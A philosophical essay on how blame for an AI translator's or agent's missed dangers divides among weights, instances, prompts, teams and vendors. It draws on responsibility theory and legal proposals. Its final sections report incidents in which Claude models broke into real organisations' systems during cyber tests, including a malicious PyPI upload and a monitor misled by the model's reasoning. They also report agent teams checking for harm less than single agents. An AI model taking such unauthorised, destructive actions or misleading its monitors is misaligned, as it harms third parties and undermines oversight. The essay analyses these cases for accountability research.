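Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. If you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it, you are somewhat receptive to reasons. But if you wouldn't have recognised $6 million as a reason too, the pattern in what you recognise makes no sense, and you wouldn't count as responsible for buying the ticket.

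The same kind of mechanism has to be at work in every situation we imagine. This condition is a response to thought experiments that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In a case of this kind, a device in a driver's brain would make her speed up if she were about to brake. She decides to speed up on her own, so the device does nothing. She couldn't have braked, yet she seems responsible for speeding. Fischer and Ravizza explain this by testing only the mechanism that actually operated, which was her own reasoning. They leave out situations where the device steps in, because a different mechanism would then be at work.

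Under this condition, if the safety prompt changes the mechanism, the hotel can't use the model's success in the second run to judge the mechanism that failed. To test that mechanism, we would have to keep the plain translation request and change the manual. A model that ignores the bleach and descaler might still object to a line telling cleaners to drink the bleach. That objection, like your reaction to the $5 million ticket, would show that the mechanism responds to some reasons of the right kind, if only very strong ones.

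Passing this test may not be enough. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he can't recognise yours. His mechanism seems to meet both conditions, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. Even if anyone who recognises one reason of a given type can recognise them all, Tony could be blind to a whole type, such as reasons to do with pain, and still be receptive to the rest. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the agent must at least have been able to recognise the reason that was actually present. So besides having a good record on ladders and wiring, the hotel's model would have to be able to notice dangerous mixtures of chemicals when it is only asked to translate.

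### What makes it the same mechanism

Whether we can learn anything about the first run from the second now depends on how we tell mechanisms apart. Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no well-developed theory of this, and rely on distinctions that seem natural.

Counting only the weights as the mechanism is too generous. Both of the hotel's runs would then use the same mechanism, but so would a run whose prompt contained a chemistry lesson or pointed out the chlorine gas. If we count every token of the input as part of the mechanism, we can't test it. Replacing the descaler with water in the manual would create a new mechanism, so we could never see how the old one responds to a different manual.

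A natural compromise is to separate the text the model works on from its instructions. The manual contains reasons, such as the fact that a cleaner could breathe in chlorine, and the instructions set up the process that handles them. Translating would then be one mechanism, and checking for dangers before translating would be another.

This distinction isn't sharp, because a client's wish for a check is itself a reason to check, and a translator who acts on it may be reasoning as she always does. Measurements could help draw it. If a safety prompt only lowers the threshold at which the model gives a warning, as prompt A did in the invented example, the model plausibly uses the same mechanism with and without the prompt. If the prompt makes the model better at telling dangerous manuals from harmless ones, it is more likely that the mechanism has changed.

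The mechanism also has to include whatever determines whether the agent looks, because dividing mechanisms more finely would leave no room for lapses. Suppose a model looks for dangers in a third of its translations without being asked. If we said it used one mechanism when it looked and another when it didn't, its successes would be no evidence about its failures. By the same reasoning, Joel would have driven home using an absent-minded mechanism that never remembers milk, and nobody would ever be responsible for forgetting anything. For the hotel's translator, the mechanism is its whole way of handling a plain translation request, whether or not it looks for dangers.

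How well a short-sighted driver responds to road signs depends on whether she is wearing her glasses. This seems to be a counterexample to a principle of Yishai Cohen's that might be used to exclude prompts from the mechanism. The principle says that whether a mechanism responds to reasons depends only on what the agent is like in itself. In *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, Cyr and Tognazzini find the principle plausible but question Cohen's argument for it, which relies on the irrelevance of being a mile from a post office. One irrelevant fact about the agent's surroundings doesn't show that all such facts are irrelevant.

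### Making a mechanism one's own

Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own, and being inside the agent's head isn't enough. Fischer and Ravizza imagine Mary, a strong supporter of abortion rights, whose brain a surgeon secretly alters so that she opposes abortion. Her new convictions respond to reasons, but in their view she isn't responsible for acting on them until she takes responsibility for the mechanism. She might do this by finding out about the operation and accepting the result.

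Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, lists three conditions for taking responsibility. The agent must see that its choices have effects in the world, accept that it is a fair target for reactions such as resentment, and base both views on evidence. Fischer is willing to drop the second condition because it would exempt a philosopher who rejects all blame on principle but otherwise seems fully responsible.

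An aid can become part of a mechanism that is someone's own in this sense. A driver who has worn glasses for years, and knows what happens when she takes them off, has taken responsibility for the way she reads road signs. A vendor's system prompt is more like the surgeon's work, because the model had no say in it. But the model had no say in its weights either, so by this standard it may have no mechanism of its own.

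A statement from the model that it accepts responsibility wouldn't change this if the model would produce the same statement whatever its choices led to. An agent with records of its past translations and of complaints about them would come closer to meeting Fischer's conditions, because it would have evidence of what its omissions cause and could change its procedure.

### Capacities that depend on other people

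Manuel Vargas holds that an agent's circumstances are part of their capacity for responsible action, a view called circumstantialism. Holroyd's *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility* compares it with a view that Victoria McGeer developed partly with Philip Pettit. Vargas and McGeer both defend praise and blame by arguing that these practices make people more sensitive to moral considerations, but they disagree about who counts as a responsible agent.

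Vargas holds that people's ability to recognise and act on moral considerations depends on the setting. For example, being reminded of a stereotype about their own group can cause people stress that impairs their reasoning. Someone can therefore be a responsible agent in one context and not in another. On this view, how sensitive someone must be to moral considerations in a given context depends on which standard would best help people become more sensitive to them.

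McGeer (2018) also counts what an agent could come to notice with other people's help. In *Scaffolding Agency*, she argues that reactions such as resentment and gratitude help develop and maintain the capacities that make people responsible. She contrasts this with two other views. One is that a community's norms decide who is responsible, much as they decide what is fashionable. The other is that people are responsible because of a feature they have regardless of the norms, just as red objects have the property that makes them look red whether or not anyone sees them. McGeer holds that the capacity is real but depends on the practice of holding people responsible.

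Holroyd applies both views to Alfred, who is drawing up a shortlist for a job. Unconscious biases make the white male candidates look stronger to him, and he knows nothing about them. Vargas would say that Alfred isn't a responsible agent in this context, because too few people know about implicit bias or how to counter it. On McGeer's view, Alfred may be responsible, because he could become sensitive to the problem if other people challenged him. Holroyd prefers McGeer's view and adds that holding Alfred responsible needn't mean blaming him, since reproach or disappointment may be more appropriate.

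On Vargas's view, the hotel's translator may likewise have the relevant capacity with a safety prompt but lack it without one, so we should look at who arranges its circumstances. McGeer's view gives weight to how the model would respond if challenged, and we might similarly credit the bare model with what it can do when reminded.

Holroyd objects to Vargas's view that people are almost always blind to some moral consideration. If such blindness removes responsible agency instead of just excusing the agent, we may never be responsible agents without qualification. Vargas could lower the standard for responsible agency, but Holroyd thinks the view would then no longer depend on circumstances. This objection matters less when we judge a single omission, because we only need to know whether the agent could notice the relevant danger in that setting.

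McGeer's view leaves unclear whose challenges count, as Holroyd also points out. Alfred's colleagues may never question an all-white, all-male shortlist. If only their reactions count, he has nobody to make him more sensitive, and McGeer's view gives the same result as Vargas's. If the most perceptive critics imaginable also count, almost anyone could learn to notice almost anything. Counting them would be like crediting a model with every capacity that some prompt could bring out, which is far too generous.

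An audience can also make people less sensitive. Jefferson and colleagues argue that street gangs do this by closing their members off emotionally from their victims. They also discuss "hostile scaffolding", which shapes people's thinking in someone else's interest, as when a casino's design encourages long gambling sessions. A system prompt that forbids a translator to comment on clients' texts could similarly stop it from giving warnings.

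Jefferson and colleagues distinguish scaffolds that work in the moment from those that work over time, and this distinction limits how far McGeer's view applies to language models. A safety prompt helps only while it is in the model's context. On McGeer's account, blame helps to build a lasting capacity, but a complaint from the hotel can't do that for a model whose weights stay fixed. It might make the model give more warnings for the rest of that conversation, but it would have a lasting effect only if somebody saved it in a memory file or used it in training.

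### Agents that can supply their own aids

Many current agents write plans and keep notes, and can call a second model to review their work. The table applies the four cases to such an agent used for translation.

| The driver's aid | The translating agent's aid | Who can bring it into use | Possible complaint against the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses in her pocket | A review tool that the agent can call | The agent | It had reason to call the tool but didn't |
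| Glasses she was never given | A safety prompt that nobody wrote | The vendor or the hotel | None |
| A checklist she could write | A plan or memory file with a reminder to check | The agent | It had evidence that it misses dangers but made no note |
| A checklist only her employer can issue | A checking scaffold that holds back the translation until a review is complete | The vendor | At most, that it didn't ask for one |

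These distinctions are less clear for a model that writes out its reasoning, because its own words become part of the text it works from. It could write "Check for anything that could injure a reader" as easily as the hotel could, so in a sense the safety prompt is always available to it. But to write that sentence, it would first have to think of checking, which the hotel's translator failed to do. The driver, by contrast, already knows that she needs her glasses. To find out whether a model has a comparable tendency to use its aids, we have to see how often it starts a check without being told to.

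### Checking in teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents checked their work when they worked alone and in teams. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that a missed case is fatal, and that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with the researchers' data, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, with all nine running on the same Claude model.

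With three of the five models, the teams' programs caught far fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, compared with about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. Although any of a team's nine agents could do these things, teams running Mythos Preview tested the program less often than single agents did, found harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, an agent found harm in 27% of team runs on average. The figure was 7% on another task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation.

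These percentages measure vigilance only indirectly, because a team whose program worked well had less harm to find. The task description also told the agents what harm to avoid, so the study shows how readily they check for a known harm without being told to test for it, which is easier than thinking of a danger nobody has mentioned.

The weights were the same in both arrangements, and coders in a team could run the program themselves. The single agents' better record is therefore good evidence that the model can start such checks without a safety prompt, at least when it works alone. This result fits Vargas's view well, since a change in the model's circumstances made it less sensitive.

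Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In their statistical analysis, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender task, and the 16% could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap, even on the sepsis task.

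Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. When the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 points, enough to match a single agent. On the recommender task, a safety lead alone made almost no difference. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead combined with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements.

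The sepsis result supports McGeer's idea that holding an agent responsible can make it more sensitive, though singling out one agent apparently helps. But the safety lead had been told to look after safety, so its success shows an assisted ability. It also had permission to fix other coders' work.

An ordinary coder had no such permission. It could still have tested the program at any time, so failing to test is like leaving one's glasses in one's pocket. Failing to fix another coder's module is easier to excuse. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents learn to follow their instructions closely, and that going beyond an assigned task can also cause harm. The basic team had no direct messaging either, so a coder that found a fault in someone else's module couldn't write to the manager about it. Like the van driver who needs her employer's checklist, the coder depended on the manager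 for the authority to act.

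## Who or what is to blame

When a team of agents misses a harm, we could blame the coder whose module failed, the manager that divided up the work, the whole team, the weights that all the agents share, or the people who set the team up. The unit of blame is whichever one we attribute the failure to. This choice hardly arises with a human translator, who has one body, one memory and one set of habits, but the equivalents of these in an AI system can be separate.

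### The candidates

The weights are the most lasting part of the hotel's translator. If the system tends to translate hazards without comment, much of that tendency comes from the weights, and retraining them could reduce it in every product that uses them. But the weights always work as part of a larger system, and other systems with the same weights may be flagging dangers in thousands of documents while the hotel's translator misses the bleach. The weights therefore seem too general a cause to blame for one page.

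The running instance, meaning the network as it processes one particular text, is a better candidate for what missed the danger, because it had the bleach paragraph in its input and other instances didn't. But the instance ends with the job, so it no longer exists when a complaint arrives the next morning. We could also blame the instance together with its prompt. That explains the failure better, but it doesn't separate what the network did from what the prompt's author did.

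The hotel's staff will naturally say that "the translator" missed the danger, because the hotel bought the deployed system, which includes any checker and persists between jobs. An investigator still has to find out which part failed. Blaming a group of agents makes sense when the fault is in how they divided the work, as when one model gets page 12 and another gets page 40. But such groups often form for a single task and can include models from several companies.

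The developer, the vendor and the hotel can foresee harms, learn from criticism and pay compensation. The main argument against blaming them is that agents make many decisions nobody reviews, so these people may have had no real chance to prevent a particular mistake.

Pando, a grove of quaking aspens in Utah, poses a similar counting problem. Its roughly 47,000 trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system. Someone whose car is hit by a falling tree wants to know which trunk fell, while someone investigating why the whole grove is vulnerable to a disease needs to study the organism the trunks share. Similarly, the hotel needs to know which job went wrong, the developer needs to know what to retrain, and an injured cleaner needs a person or company that can pay.

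### Counting agents for the law

Lawyers face this problem when they try to hold someone liable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can say which of them chose the contractor's network, or even how many AI agents there were.

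Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human who can be held responsible for it, much as banking rules tie each account to a known customer. Thick identity sorts AIs into separate, lasting agents with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both, because people can't supervise every decision they delegate. If the law could punish only the employer for a murder an employee commits at work, the employee, who could most easily prevent it, would have no legal reason to do so.

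A penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Punishing one then deters neither, so the law has to punish both. Copies of a model could resemble the twins in the first case if each copy aims to be the one that does the task, or in the second if each aims only to get the task done.

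Their solution is the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves in a public register, which supplies thin identity. An AI manager would hold a digital key, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried a certificate from that key. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions, for example to inspect network settings but not change them, or to spend up to $100. The company would be responsible for what they did with those permissions.

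Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without further effort. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals risks losing these resources, so it has reason to choose carefully. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money and stop operating. The surviving companies should then behave like single agents with coherent goals, without anyone having to examine the models or decide what an agent is.

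### Incentives and capacities

An A-corp's boundary is set by permissions and property, so it matches incentives much more closely than capacities. Suppose the hotel's translator were an A-corp, and the law made such companies pay for any harm they caused. It would have to compensate an injured cleaner even if none of its models could have noticed the bleach. This could be a good rule, because it would give the manager a reason to pay for a checker. The signed record of the company's actions could also show whether the translator had called a checker. But the payment wouldn't show whether the translator lacked the capacity to notice the bleach or had it and failed to use it.

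Incentives also depend on existing capacities. The threat of a lawsuit could lead a manager to set up routine checks, but it can't make a model detect a hazard that it doesn't recognise or wouldn't check for.

One objection is that AIs don't fear punishment. Arbel and colleagues reply that punishment can deter any agent that changes its behaviour when the consequences of its options change. Critics may also worry that an A-corp would give resources to an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to rebel. Arbel and colleagues reply that the law allows a company's assets to be monitored and confiscated, and that an AI with a legal way to build up resources has less to gain by rebelling. They add that if A-corps came to own much of the economy, governments could tax them and redistribute the money.

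The owners are a harder problem. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to what they had invested, so a vendor could put a risky AI translator into a company with few assets. Courts could still pursue owners who underfunded the company, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing, and lawmakers could make the rule stricter. Owners could also take the profits, which would give the AIs less reason to protect the company's money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners may find it worthwhile to let their AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But a salary seems unlikely to motivate a translator whose only apparent goal is to finish the next file.

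### Responsibility as a whole

Hanson, whose extended agents include every important participant in an action, also assigns moral responsibility to the whole agent, which he calls joint responsibility. In one example, two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson doesn't think the car is responsible by itself, since it has no awareness or choice. But nobody could be responsible for the killing unless it had happened, and it took both people and the car to kill the victim. He concludes that all three are responsible together, as one agent.

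This argument would wrongly make the victim part of what we blame, because the murder also required a victim who would give chase. Hanson considers the objection that the car is responsible only in the sense that a high wind is responsible for blowing down a tree. He replies that people can't always separate what humans and computers contribute, especially when the computer system learns. That is sometimes true, but in the hotel's case an investigator can separate much of it by rerunning the model on the same manual with and without a safety prompt, or by trying another model.

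Hanson is more convincing about remedies. He thinks penalties such as suspending a reckless driver's licence, or taking away a toy that a child is misusing, are best understood as breaking up a harmful combination of person and object. A regulator could similarly let a model translate menus but not safety manuals, without deciding what the model deserves.

The philosopher Neil Levy sets a stricter test in *Socializing Responsibility* (2018). He starts from Fischer's view that responsible agents act from a process that responds to reasons, but he doesn't assume the process must be inside one person. In John Searle's thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. A popular reply is that the person and the book together form a system that understands Chinese. Levy applies similar reasoning to a man who commits a murder while a team of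 neuroscientists controls his brain. If each scientist handles only a little of the information, none of them may grasp what they are helping to do. Yet the man and the scientists together might respond to reasons well enough to be an agent we can blame.

A car doesn't pass this test just because a murder couldn't have happened without it. Levy thinks few real groups may pass it. A deployed translator might come closer than a car if it held back dangerous manuals and released harmless ones across a wide range of hazards. But Levy's real-world examples are nations and corporations, which can pay compensation and apologise. A translator has no money, and its apologies would mean little if it apologised to anyone who complained.

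### Whether shared blame lets people escape

Levy points out that several agents may share responsibility without any one agent's share getting smaller. The two murderers in Hanson's example are both fully guilty. A vendor might like to say that "the system" missed the bleach, because then nobody in particular seems to be at fault, but sharing responsibility with others may not reduce the vendor's own. The parties do have to divide the cost of compensation, because the cleaner should be paid only once.

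Levy's view does excuse some people. Until the mid-1980s, doctors had no good reason to think that bacteria caused peptic ulcers, so we can't blame them for not prescribing antibiotics. Members of an organisation are similarly blameless if they lack the information needed to see a harm and aren't at fault for lacking it. Levy accepts that this may leave nobody to blame. This excuse would probably cover a hotel clerk whose screen has only a "translate" button, but it wouldn't cover a vendor that avoids testing its product on dangerous manuals so that it won't find out how many dangers the product misses.

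Sharing responsibility can weaken the checks that prevent harm. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams sometimes checked for harm less than single agents did, apparently because each left the problem to the others. Vendors and hotels may make the same mistake if each assumes the other is testing the translator. A contract that specifies who has to test it would help prevent this and make it easier to assign blame if the translator fails.

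### Four versions of the bleach case

Suppose the hotel's translator misses the bleach in four situations. In the first, nobody has ever written a safety prompt for it. In the second, the vendor had a safety prompt but removed it because the warnings slowed jobs down. In the third, a scaffold normally has a second model review each translation, but a faulty update makes the scaffold approve everything. In the fourth, the translator can call a checking tool at any time but doesn't.

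The table applies four approaches to these cases. "Control of the aid" means asking who could easily have supplied or used the aid and had reason to think it was needed. The A-corp column assumes the company has to pay for any harm it causes.

| What went wrong | Control of the aid | A-corp, from Arbel and colleagues | Joint responsibility, from Hanson | Extended agents, from Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
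| No safety prompt existed | The vendor, if it had reason to expect missed dangers | The company pays; the owner may also be liable if a prompt was an obvious precaution | The people, model and scaffold that produced the translation, as a whole | Anyone who should have known that the translator needed a prompt |
| The vendor removed the prompt | The vendor | The company pays; the owner is also liable if it ordered the removal | The same whole, including whoever removed the prompt | The staff who knew what the prompt was for, and perhaps the vendor as a company |
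| The checking scaffold broke | Whoever maintained it, if a simple test would have revealed the fault | The company pays; the owner is also liable if it was careless | The same whole, including the broken checker | Perhaps the vendor as a company, if its staff together had signs of the fault that none of them could see alone |
| The agent didn't call the checker | The agent, if it had reason to call it; also the vendor, if it knew that the agent rarely did | The company pays; the owner is probably not liable | The people, model and scaffold, without the checker | The agent, if it responds to such reasons by itself; otherwise perhaps a larger system |

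Hanson's verdict is nearly the same in every row, although the vendor behaved much worse when it removed a working prompt than when its scaffold broke without warning. The A-corp also pays in every case, which is good for the cleaner but doesn't establish who was at fault. Asking who controlled the aid distinguishes the cases best. On Levy's approach, an organisation can also be at fault when none of its members is.

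The agent that doesn't call its checker is the most plausible example of a lapse, because it has the aid and doesn't use it, like the driver with her glasses in her pocket. But if it calls the checker on only one dangerous manual in 200, it has no reliable habit to lapse from, and the vendor should have made the check automatic. The model's record matters in the other three cases too. A model that usually flags dangers without any aid may have lapsed when it missed the bleach, even if the vendor was also wrong to remove the prompt.

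### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Real incidents can combine several of these failures. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such tests, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately run the models without its usual cyber safeguards and that the misconfiguration was in an outside partner's test environment.

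At first, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, partly because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment in which it also blamed the models' behaviour. It concluded that they had acted recklessly and that some had interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

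Mythos 5 was the worst case. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It had some excuse, because the people who set up the exercise had told it something false. Levy argues that someone who reasonably trusts an authority can be blameless for a false belief. That excuse was good at the start of the run but weakened as evidence accumulated. The model remarked that one website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". It then wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, and decided that it was probably in a simulation.

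To test whether the model could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each result from the run to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

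So the same weights could usually recognise the evidence when asked about it. But that is an assisted ability, because the question specified what to consider and the missing context had included the false statement about internet access. The failure also differs from the hotel's, because Mythos 5 had often considered whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. In 72% of its actions, it described the results as part of the simulation. Simply prompting it to ask that question might not have helped much.

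Claude Opus 4.7 failed in another way, by not noticing that it lacked permission to attack. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked, it usually said that the company was real, but it also usually said that it had permission to attack. When researchers asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. In replays, adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the company from 69% to 23%. Most of the remaining actions only read information.

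### Dividing the blame for the break-ins

Thin identity was easy to establish here, since everyone knew whose models these were and who was testing them. It is harder to say how many agents were involved, because the Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs. All four mistook the same company for the target. If only one had done so, we might have attributed it to an unlucky sample. Since all four did, the weights seem to tend toward this mistake in that situation, so it makes more sense to blame the weights and the setup than any one instance.

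Replays with other models help separate the effects of the weights from those of the setup. Anthropic took the record of the Mythos 5 incident up to the point where the model committed to its plan, and had different models choose the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. The replays covered only one step, and the newer models were continuing another model's work. Still, the results show that the setup didn't force the attack and that the weights made a large difference.

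The people involved also made mistakes, several of which resemble the versions of the hotel case:

- A missing instruction: none of the prompts said which systems were off limits. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the limits just before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time, so a scaffold that repeated the reminder would probably have worked better than a single sentence at the start.
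- Missing safeguards: Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. They would also have blocked the exercises themselves, so there was a good reason to leave them off, but this made it more important to check that the models really were cut off from the internet.
- A broken control: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command didn't work because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but also went on to break into an outside party's machine.

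A failed command to stop doesn't excuse the break-in, since the model could have waited until its budget ran out, but it does increase Anthropic's share of the blame. Another model behaved much better when it was allowed to quit. When researchers replayed the incident involving an internal research model and told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone down.

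An A-corp might have given Anthropic and its partner stronger reasons to test the connection, but the threat of damages probably wouldn't have restrained Mythos 5, since an agent that treats its victims as simulated has no reason to expect them to sue. A second model might not have caught the problem either. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

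Some of the fault lies in training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Blaming the weights therefore also implicates the people who chose them, although it is still unclear what they could have foreseen. Anthropic says that the evidence at the time was weak and that both versions behaved similarly in its tests. METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.
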